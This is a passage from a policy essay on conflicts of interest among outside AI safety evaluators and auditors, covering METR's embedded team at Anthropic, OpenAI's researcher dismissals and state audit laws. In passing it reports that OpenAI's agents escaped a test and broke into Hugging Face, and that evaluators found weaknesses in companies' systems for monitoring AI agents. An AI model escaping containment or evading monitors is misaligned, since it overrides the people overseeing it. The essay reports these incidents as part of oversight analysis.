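But an insurer cares only about the losses it has to cover. Suppose a policy pays at most $2 billion, and a better audit would reduce the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The audit would save the insurer an average of $10 million a year, so the insurer would pay no more than that for it. The same audit would save society as a whole an average of $500 million a year. Liability for the rest of the damages might give the AI company its own reason to pay for a better audit, but only if a court could hold the company responsible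 and it had the money to pay.

A higher policy limit would improve the insurer's incentive, but fewer insurers could afford to offer it. Insurers also have very little experience of serious AI accidents on which to base a premium. Brundage and colleagues mention that some insurers are asking governments to let them exclude AI risks from their policies, which suggests they are reluctant to cover the largest ones. If only one or two companies sold such insurance, they could charge high premiums without auditing carefully.

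Insurers would also have to hire auditors from the same small pool. They could pay market salaries, and they would want to keep anyone who saved them from a large claim. But an insurer's auditor could still go easy on an AI company in the hope of joining it, and the insurer might not find out until it had to pay for the damage.

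## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Six METR researchers now have office space at Anthropic. They are embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with almost as much access as an employee. Arthur Andersen's auditors similarly had offices in Enron's headquarters. Unlike Andersen, METR takes no money from the company it examines, but its researchers work alongside people who may become their friends, at a company that could offer them jobs or end the arrangement.

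### From short visits to a permanent team

AI companies let evaluators in for short visits before they promised to embed them. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. That summer, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor to investigate, and METR took no payment, according to CNBC (2026).

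On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development and proposing "embedded evaluators who have employee-like access to verify safety practices and report incidents," as quoted in Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the same day that his company would follow, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The White House accord at the end of the month encouraged companies to work with an outside auditor, but left open who would pay, how much access auditors would get and whom they would report to.

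Anthropic also announced in September that it would embed staff from Faculty, the consulting firm Accenture's specialist AI business, to test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. CNBC reported that Anthropic is paying for this work because of its "importance and urgency," but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Kalkar and colleagues propose a common fund for this purpose.

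Accenture has another financial tie to Anthropic through a joint business group the two companies set up in December 2025 to help large firms adopt Claude. Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on the model. A harsh evaluation could therefore cost Accenture its evaluation fees and damage a product its consultants recommend to customers. Andersen was in a similar position at Enron, where it earned more from other services than from the audit.

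METR negotiated more over publication than over money. Anthropic and OpenAI had both wanted considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. On October 14, METR proposed that AI companies allow private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and access limits. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. The company gave up any right to veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can still require certain redactions.

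METR probably had more bargaining power that autumn than ever before, because Anthropic had publicly promised to embed evaluators and very few organizations could supply them. The shortage of qualified people usually hurts outside oversight, but here it may have helped METR get better terms.

### What six people can do

Anthropic is creating three levels of access for evaluators, which Reuters described.

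| Level | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object publicly | None |
| 3 | Close to an employee's | Similar to level 2 | METR |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says that after this review it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. This is a sensible way to build trust with an evaluator, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to avoid offending Anthropic in the current review.

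METR's team has Anthropic laptops and can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on similar risks, according to UA.News.

METR can easily afford to place six researchers inside an AI company without Anthropic's money. Even at the top of its advertised pay scale, their salaries would total about $3 million a year, or 4 percent of the $71 million it raised in six months. Finding enough people is much harder. Placing six researchers in each of four companies would take 24 of the roughly 35 staff METR had in August.

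Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that METR can audit even one company. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Krell replies that bank examiners work in full teams with rotating members and follow procedures established over decades. He still prefers six evaluators to none, and suggests treating their work as a pilot.

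Rotation also limits familiarity, but it requires more people. Suppose each evaluator spends one year at a company and then stays away from it for two. Every post then needs three people, so six posts at Anthropic need 18. The same 18 could fill six posts at OpenAI if they went there in their second year and did other work in their third. But neither company is likely to welcome someone who has just spent a year with access to its main rival's secrets. With a separate group for each company, METR would need 36 people, about its whole staff.

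OpenAI's first placement after its September pledge was smaller. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's system for detecting misbehavior by its own agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors for longer work, including four months by a team of six from Apollo Research.

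### METR's study of Anthropic's research

METR's study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research began before the embedded program and was separate from it, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But METR's staff depended on Anthropic's data and employees much as embedded evaluators do, so the study shows how such work operates in practice. They worked on it from August 12 to October 29 and published it on November 5.

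METR, quoted by the newsletter writer Zvi, says Anthropic gave it test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and spending on AI agents, and records of which employees were responsible for which advances. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff on topics agreed in advance, which excluded the most sensitive ones. It says Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases.

Two Anthropic researchers worked especially closely with METR, which believed the two knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring this kind of acceleration. They met often with METR's staff, collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on the work. METR might have misunderstood much of the data without their help, but their involvement also meant that Anthropic employees helped select and interpret the evidence about Anthropic.

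METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence because staff had put little thought into them and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

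However, METR said its view of what might slow further progress had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Each change may well have been an improvement, but an evaluator whose view changes with each new batch of data depends heavily on the company to supply the right data in time.

#### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. For this study, Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, according to the German translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

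METR admitted that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. That would increase the risks METR was worried about. This is a serious argument, since a safety report should not help others build dangerous systems sooner. But the redactions would also benefit Anthropic commercially, and outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more for any particular passage.

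Who the evaluators are and what ties they have matter much more when readers can't check the evidence. The agreement for the six embedded researchers should help because it limits redactions to narrowly defined categories, though how much it helps will depend on how broadly Anthropic interprets those categories.

#### Whether the findings favored Anthropic

The study's main finding of rapid acceleration is a poor test of METR's independence because it could have hurt Anthropic by giving regulators a reason to intervene, or helped it by giving investors a reason to buy shares. When the study appeared, Anthropic was planning to list its shares later that month in what could be the largest share offering ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

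METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are better evidence. In May, METR (2026) wrote of one section of the February report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It objected to the report's overall argument and to its use of a staff survey that had problems with sample size and question framing. In November, METR found that the public August report had understated how much Anthropic's research was accelerating.

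Anthropic gave METR much greater access after the May review, so criticism does not automatically end the relationship. But both reviews criticized the quality of Anthropic's reports, and a finding that a profitable new model was too dangerous to release would test the relationship more.

### Shares, friends, job offers and access

An evaluator who used to work for an AI company may still own its shares. If the hypothetical researcher from the earlier examples held $2.4 million in shares and a critical report lowered the price by 5 percent, the researcher would lose $120,000. Anthropic's listing would sharpen this conflict because the share price would react to news every day. It would also make the conflict easier to remove, since after any waiting period evaluators could no longer say that their shares were impossible to sell.

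Donors' shares can also cause suspicion. Protos reported a claim by Substack writer Kevin Bass that METR's funding ultimately depends on Anthropic shares linked to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Bass argued that the money reaches METR through two philanthropic organizations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving. Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive said the shares had not gone to Coefficient Giving.

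Protos did not verify Bass's claim, and neither organization appears on METR's published list of supporters. But the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds, so it isn't enough to confirm or rule out the claim.

Familiarity is harder to avoid because embedded evaluators need it to do their job. An employee is more likely to mention a worrying test result to someone they have lunch with than to a stranger with a list of questions. After several months, though, the evaluator may find it unpleasant to write that the same employee's safety work is inadequate. Some of these relationships began before the program, since METR's former research lead moved to Anthropic. A METR researcher who does not work at Anthropic could partly remedy this by checking the team's conclusions against its evidence, as a second partner does in a financial audit.

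Embedding also lets Anthropic watch six METR researchers do much the same work as its own risk assessment staff, so it will soon know which of them it would like to hire. The prospect of a job might make some of them more lenient, as patent examiners were towards likely employers, and lead others to search harder for problems to impress the safety team.

Even if nobody's judgement suffers, one job offer could remove a sixth of the team, and METR would have to replace someone who had spent months learning how Anthropic works. Anthropic could weaken its evaluators by recruiting well, without intending to weaken them.

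Finally, evaluators depend on the company for access. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, and Kalkar and colleagues write that independent evaluation depends on the "goodwill" of a few AI companies. Anthropic released a model in September without giving Britain's AI Security Institute its usual early access, which shows that even a government can lose access quickly. A company can also weaken an evaluation by answering questions slowly or deciding that more topics are too sensitive.

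METR's best protection is its right to tell the public about limits on its work. If Anthropic dismissed the team after a critical report, journalists and politicians would notice, and people would doubt the company's promise to welcome evaluators. That gives Anthropic a good reason to keep METR, but only while people are paying attention.

### METR's rules on conflicts of interest

METR says that accurate and impartial assessments are its highest priority. Four commitments on METR's website are meant to protect them.

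| Commitment | What it prevents | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| METR has not accepted funding from AI companies | Fear of losing a fee | Free use of the companies' models |
| METR cannot accept gifts made by, or at the direction of, employees of leading AI companies | Employees influencing METR through donations | Donations from other people with a stake in the companies |
| METR reduces conflicts of interest "where possible" | Conflicts that METR can remove | Conflicts that METR judges it cannot remove |
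| METR discloses the remaining conflicts in its reports on companies | Hidden conflicts | The conflicts themselves |

METR needs free access to models for its evaluations, research and engineering. This support is less dangerous than cash because METR can't pay salaries with it, but a company could still damage METR's work by withdrawing that access.

The words "where possible" leave METR a lot of discretion. In a team of 35, it may be impossible to replace the only person who understands a particular training method, so METR might reasonably keep that person on an assessment and disclose the conflict. A stricter rule would remove the conflict but might make the assessment worse.

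Disclosure works for shares and past jobs, but hardly anyone would disclose that they hope to work at Anthropic, and people may not know how much friendship has influenced them. Barnes went beyond disclosure and sold her OpenAI shares.

Disclosing a conflict of interest is also most useful to readers who can check the work. Someone who distrusted an author could repeat the analysis if METR published all its data, but with most of the important evidence redacted, they could only decide whether to trust the author. An evaluator that lets a company redact freely therefore needs stricter conflict rules than one that publishes everything.

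Other evaluators have made different choices about money. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be "fairly compensated for their work." Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds tests for AI models, raised $40 million in August and has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year. METR can refuse payment because it has generous donors, but donors are unlikely to support dozens of evaluators on the same scale. For the field to grow much larger, many evaluators will need fees, investors or public money.

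### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Embedded evaluators can learn little if employees are afraid to talk to them. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak linked their dismissals to their contacts with outside evaluators.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said OpenAI had told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

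Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organizations, which he took as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property. He denied leaking anything. He had worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The three researchers' open letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI rejected this account. It said the researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organization, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. It did not say publicly what else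 the researchers had done.

The public can't determine which account is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't release without exposing more confidential information or harming the former employees. But the researchers say they never received a specific written accusation, which makes it difficult for them to respond.

The dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators even if OpenAI's account is accurate. An employee who doesn't know which disclosure was forbidden has good reason to say less about everything. Balesni said some former colleagues feared that the company would search their personal phones for messages to the three researchers or to outside groups. Wang warned that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next.

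This matters more at OpenAI because the assessors it invited in November cannot read its internal Slack messages, so they need staff to tell them what they have missed. The private interviews METR proposed a few days after the dispute became public would help, but only if employees trusted that their managers would not identify them. Clear written rules on what staff may tell an evaluator would protect both the company's secrets and the employees who speak.

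Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but so far it has not. OpenAI said at the time that it agreed with the researchers' recommendations and was still committed to outside assessors. METR published its test of OpenAI's monitoring two weeks later, and in November it agreed to do two more assessments. The formal relationship has survived, but it is much harder to know whether employees now speak to METR as freely as Korbak did.

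### Whether evaluators and companies form one social circle

Some people in AI safety think the problem goes beyond individual shareholdings and friendships, and that evaluators can be independent of AI companies only if the two groups have different cultures, friends and career prospects. To show how the groups overlap, they point to people such as Barnes, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, and Jade Leung, who led OpenAI's governance team before she joined Britain's AI Security Institute. If evaluators and company staff learned to think about AI in the same few places, they may all overlook the same dangers.

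Defenders of evaluators usually reply that METR takes no payment from AI companies, that evaluators publish their rules on conflicts of interest, and that former insiders know where to look for problems. Financial regulators also hire from the industry they oversee, because few other people understand it. Defenders therefore want critics to identify specific decisions that were too lenient instead of listing people's former jobs.

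Refusing payment is a good answer to critics who say evaluators depend on AI companies financially, but not to those who say evaluators and companies think alike. Thinking alike could affect which tests evaluators choose, as well as how lenient their reports are. An evaluator might do every test honestly and still test mainly for the dangers that worry its friends at the companies. Kalkar and colleagues fear that embedding evaluators in AI companies will make independent evaluation serve the companies' purposes. They want more attention to how AI affects people in ordinary use, for example when an employer uses it to screen job applicants.

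The argument about expertise is stronger. METR needed two Anthropic specialists to help it interpret the company's data, and an evaluator with no experience of such companies would have depended on them even more. Former employees can help an evaluator rely less on the company's explanations, but they may also have more friends there.

People in the same circle are not always gentle with the companies. Balesni, while still at OpenAI, wrote that he thought AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill all humans. Korbak said publicly that he was unhappy with much of what the company did. Some critics think evaluators' social ties make them too soft on AI companies, while Bass accuses the same network of exaggerating AI's dangers and thereby raising Anthropic's value.

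Evaluators with fewer personal ties to AI companies would be useful, but they may have other conflicts of interest. Accenture's staff probably have fewer friends at Anthropic than METR's researchers do, and a large consulting firm can supply many more people. But Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluations, and Accenture makes money by helping customers use Claude.

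## Rules on who may audit an AI company

Anthropic and OpenAI chose the evaluators who work inside them, and METR wrote its own rules on conflicts of interest. State legislators have begun to regulate both how evaluators are chosen and their conflicts of interest. From 2028 Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an auditor every year, and California will set standards for auditors. Neither state will bar auditors from taking a job at an AI company the day after they finish auditing it.

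### Compulsory audits in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires these audits of "large frontier developers", meaning those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. California and New York also have laws on the most capable models, but neither state requires independent audits, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

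The auditor must judge whether the company has complied with the act's main safety rules, which include publishing and following a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, but the act does not require testing a model. Much of the work could therefore go to people who are good at comparing a company's conduct with its written promises, who are easier to find than elicitation specialists. However, an auditor without elicitation specialists would struggle to tell whether the company's own tests were any good.

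An early version of the Illinois bill was vague about who could audit AI companies. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* quotes John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, who saw nothing in it to "prohibit my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor." Legislators then amended the bill, and the act now requires "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of powerful AI models. An accounting firm could probably qualify by contracting with a few experts, but a new nonprofit might not, even with excellent founders, because it would have no experience as an employer.

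A company may not hire an auditor if either has a "financial interest" in the other. The act doesn't define the term or exempt small holdings. It clearly prevents an auditing firm from owning shares in the company it audits, but it is less clear whether an engineer at the firm may own some. The audit report must disclose the conflicts of interest of everyone involved, which would make little sense if any such conflict disqualified the firm. On that reading, the engineer could work on the audit as long as the report disclosed the shares. A court might also have to decide whether Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic gives it a financial interest in Anthropic.

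The act's audit provisions don't restrict what jobs auditors hold before or after an audit. An engineer could leave OpenAI in December and help audit it in January, and the lead auditor could sign the report and start work at OpenAI the next day.

Outsiders may still be able to see such moves. The report must list the people who worked on the audit, and the company must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it. Journalists could then check where the auditors went next, unless the company can justify removing the names on grounds such as security. Recruiters at other AI companies could also use the list to find people to hire.

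### Registered auditors in California

California regulates auditors but does not make AI companies hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on the subject on September 9, 2026.

AB 1405 has the more detailed rules on jobs (text in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From 2029, anyone who audits an AI system's controls for compliance with state law will have to register with the state's Government Operations Agency. A registered auditor may not assign someone to an audit if, in the previous 12 months, the audited company employed that person in a role with material responsibility for what the audit examines. People may not seek, negotiate for or accept a job with the company while they are working on its audit.

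The ban on job talks applies to the auditors but not to the company, so a company could approach several members of the team halfway through an audit. Anyone who wanted to hear more would have to leave the audit first. This keeps people who are negotiating for a job from working on the report, but it also lets a company disrupt an audit by recruiting.

Earlier drafts of the law were stricter. The first barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. A later draft added a ban on auditing any company that had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months, whatever the auditor's role there. The final law dropped the ban on taking a job with an audited company and narrowed the ban on auditing a former employer.

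AB 1405 disqualifies an auditor with a financial interest that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence, but sets no threshold for shareholdings. The agency can add its own standards, so it could still set one. Licensed accountants and their firms can follow their profession's code instead of these rules. An engineer at an accounting firm and one at METR could therefore do the same kind of audit under different restrictions.

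AB 1405 also bars auditors from retaliating against employees who report violations to the state attorney general. An employee can, for example, report a suspicion that a colleague is softening an audit report in the hope of a job at the audited company.

The other bill, SB 813, deals with independent verification organizations. The enacted version, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the same agency until January 1, 2028, to publish criteria for designating them. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. It must also set up working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, so the companies likely to hire auditors in the future will have a say in what counts as independence.

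No company has to use a designated organization. An earlier version of SB 813 would have given companies a strong reason to, because meeting an accredited organization's standards could have shielded them from some lawsuits, according to the Institute for Law and AI. Under the enacted version, an audit is relevant evidence in a case about harm but does not decide the outcome. Some companies may still pay for an audit for that reason, but this will create less work for auditors than a legal requirement would.

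| Law | Shares | Earlier jobs at the company | Later jobs at the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | No "financial interest" between the company and the auditor; staff disclose their conflicts | No limit | No limit |
| California AB 1405 | No interest likely to impair independence | 12 months, for people responsible for what the audit examines | No job talks during the audit; no limit afterwards |
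| California SB 813 | No fixed limit | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |

Illinois requires audits but doesn't restrict auditors' jobs. California's AB 1405 does restrict them, but it doesn't require audits and probably won't apply to the Illinois ones, because "state law" in a California statute most naturally means California's own. An AI company could choose a California-registered auditor for its Illinois audit, but it wouldn't have to.

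Other states are moving in the same direction. Kalkar and colleagues describe a Connecticut pilot, signed into law in May 2026, that lets the state select up to five verification organizations. They also mention an Ohio bill that would offer a voluntary license to organizations that can show they are independent of the AI industry. This is much harder to show than independence from one company.

### The federal bill

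Congress could replace some of these state rules. In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. PolicyRisk reports that it would require annual outside audits. The largest developers would also need assessments by verification organizations, which a Commerce Department under secretary would license and oversee, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Trahan's office. Kalkar and colleagues say these assessments would happen every six months.

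According to PolicyRisk's summary, the licensed organizations would have to follow conflict-of-interest rules, and the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, would monitor whether the market had enough capacity. Monitoring capacity is a sensible precaution because a company that now lets in a few evaluators by choice might need one team for its yearly audit and another for two assessments a year.

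The bill would override state laws that place new auditing duties on AI developers, according to the legislation-tracking service BillTrack50. Those laws very likely include the Illinois audit requirement. AB 1405 might survive because its duties fall mainly on auditors. The Illinois act partly prepares for a federal law by letting companies comply with a designated federal regime instead, if that regime requires audits that are at least roughly as strict.

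None of this is imminent. The House referred the bill to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and in September the regulatory news service MLex (2026) described federal AI legislation as stalled.

### How many people a rule excludes

Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves in both directions between AI companies and auditors. How much a wait before auditing reduces the supply of qualified auditors depends mostly on whether it applies to one company or to the whole industry.

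Suppose 200 people are qualified to audit AI companies, and 120 of them worked for one of four companies in the past two years, 30 at each. If a rule bars those 120 people only from auditing their former employer, 170 people remain available to audit each of the four companies. If it bars them from auditing any of the four, only 80 remain.

The length of the wait also affects how many people the rule excludes. If the 120 left their companies at an even pace, a one-year wait would exclude half as many as a two-year wait.

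| Who has to wait | People available for each audit, one-year wait | People available for each audit, two-year wait |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 200 | 200 |
| Recent staff of the company under audit | 185 | 170 |
| Recent staff of any of the four companies | 140 | 80 |

California's rule excludes even fewer people than the one-year figures suggest, because it covers only those who worked on what the audit examines. If only a third of the 15 people who left a company in the past year had done such work, the rule would exclude five and leave 195. But a broad audit of the kind Brundage and colleagues propose covers training, security, releases and internal use, so almost any technical job at the company could count, and the number remaining would fall towards 185.

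A pool of 80 may be too small if all four companies need auditors at once. Suppose each audit takes a team of 25, and half of the qualified people are willing to do the work. Under the company-specific rule, 100 people are willing and eligible to audit at least one of the companies, just enough for four teams. Under the industry-wide rule with a two-year wait, 40 are willing and eligible, enough for one full team.

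The industry-wide rule also disproportionately excludes the most experienced people. Suppose 120 of the 200 have worked directly on the most capable models, and 100 of those are recent company staff. The company-specific rule leaves 95 experienced people for each audit, while the industry-wide rule leaves 20. The industry-wide rule therefore reduces the number of experienced people by 83 percent, compared with 60 percent for all eligible people.

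There are still arguments for the stricter rule. People who have worked at one AI company often have friends at the others and may want to return to the industry. A company may also object, with some reason, to showing its training methods to someone who left its main rival six months ago. And many researchers have worked for more than one company, so the company-specific rule excludes more people than it seems to. If each of the 120 had recent ties to two of the four companies, that rule would leave 140 people eligible for each audit.

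Given these numbers, though, an industry-wide wait of two years seems to exclude too many people while the profession is so small. It would also stop people like Josh Engels, who went from Google DeepMind to METR within a few months, from auditing any of the four companies when they know most about how such companies work.

Brundage and colleagues' exception for subcontractors would recover some of this knowledge. A former employee could, for example, explain to the lead auditor how the company records its training runs, without helping to judge whether the runs were safe. But a lead auditor who doesn't know the system can't easily tell when the former employee has left something out. The arrangement may also conflict with AB 1405, which has no exception for narrow tasks. A registered auditor in California probably couldn't assign the former employee to the part of the audit where their knowledge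 was most recent. An auditor in Illinois could, if the report disclosed the person's tie to the company.

### Selling the shares

A rule on shares can reasonably be stricter than a rule on past jobs, because people can sell their shares but can't undo a job. Brundage and colleagues would ban lead auditors from holding direct equity, and Kalkar and colleagues endorse a wider ban. Both bans apply only to shares in the company under audit.

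An auditor of Anthropic who owned shares in OpenAI might profit from a harsh report. Requiring auditors to sell their shares in every leading AI company would prevent this.

The number of people this rule would exclude depends on how many can sell their shares. Suppose 60 of the 120, 15 from each company, still hold shares in their former company that they can't sell. If those 60 could not work on any audit, and a company's recent staff also had to wait two years before auditing it, 125 people would remain for each audit. If all but 12 of the 60 found a buyer, 161 would remain. Making shares easier to sell would therefore enlarge the pool without weakening the rule.

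Former staff of Google and Meta can sell their shares easily because both companies are publicly traded, but a private AI company can keep a former employee from auditing it by delaying the sale of their shares. A law could require companies to buy back the shares of anyone who joins a registered auditor, at the price of the latest sale. Setting the price by formula would matter because a company that could choose the price could reward some auditors and punish others.

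Anthropic's planned stock-market listing would help, though not immediately. Existing shareholders usually must agree not to sell for up to about six months after a listing. If Anthropic listed by the end of 2026 on those terms, its former staff could sell by the middle of 2027, before the first compulsory audits in Illinois. Someone with shares in OpenAI would still have to wait for OpenAI's own listing or a private sale.

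Once a company is publicly listed, an auditor who has seen its confidential test results generally can't trade its shares based on that information. Auditors who own shares would therefore have to sell them before getting access. An auditor who kept their shares and then discovered a serious flaw might be unable to sell legally before reporting it.

Index funds buy the shares of large listed companies, so most people with a pension fund could soon own a tiny part of Anthropic. The word "direct" in Brundage and colleagues' proposal avoids disqualifying all of them as auditors. The Illinois act would be clearer with a similar word.

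Tax may also make people reluctant to sell their holdings, and private auditors can't defer it as American officials can. Congress could extend the deferral to licensed auditors at little cost. If each of the 60 people in the example owed $380,000, like the invented researcher, the government would postpone about $23 million of tax and collect much of it when they sold their new investments.

### Bans on later jobs

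The ban on later jobs, which California dropped, might have made auditors less lenient towards companies they hoped to join, but it would also have made auditing a less attractive job.

In the earlier example of two invented job offers, an evaluator pays $400,000 a year and an AI company pays $750,000. An auditor who has to wait a year before joining the company loses $350,000 if they can keep auditing in the meantime, and the full $750,000 if they have to go without work. The loss is greater if the company's share price rises during the wait, because a grant of the same dollar value will then contain fewer shares.

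Most auditors would not bear this cost, since some never want to leave. Suppose 40 percent would like to move to the company after two years. The average recruit would expect to lose $140,000 from a ban that lets them keep working, or $300,000 from one that does not. To compensate, the evaluator would have to raise its salary from $400,000 to about $470,000 in the first case and $550,000 in the second. METR could afford to pay $470,000, but government offices could not afford either salary.

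Auditors lose much less if they can join an AI company they haven't audited. Someone who had audited only Anthropic could go straight to Google and lose little or nothing. METR's researchers, who assess several companies, would have fewer places to go. An auditing organization could assign each person to only one company, but it would then have to cut back on the rotation that keeps auditors from becoming too familiar with the companies they audit.

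The effect of a ban also depends on how often audits take place. If they are yearly, a 12-month ban would never run out for someone who worked on every audit, so that person would have to miss one before joining the company. This might be an advantage, because the lead auditor would have a year to train a successor and the company would gain nothing by making an offer just before the report was due.

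Auditing organizations could soften a ban by paying people during the wait, as some banks and trading firms do when staff leave. In the example, this would cost $400,000 for each person who leaves, or an average of $160,000 per recruit, but all of it would go to people who leave. The same money could instead fund a bonus of about $267,000 for each of the 60 percent who stay. Paying the bonus only after several years would make it work more like a company's equity.

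An auditing organization could also attract people in ways that cost less, such as promising senior posts to those who stay, letting them publish more under their own names, or giving them time for their own research. Compulsory audits should help too, by making the work more secure.

An auditing organization in California probably can't ban its auditors from later joining AI companies, because the state generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop people from taking another job. A lasting restriction would have to come from legislation.

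Legislators could also put the burden on the company, as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does, by requiring an AI company that hires a member of its audit team to use another auditor for a year. But a company that wanted to replace a strict auditor could then disqualify the whole organization by hiring one of its engineers. Because so few organizations are qualified, the company might also claim that it could not find a replacement. A public body would need to choose the next auditor to prevent the company from using a job offer to get a more lenient one.
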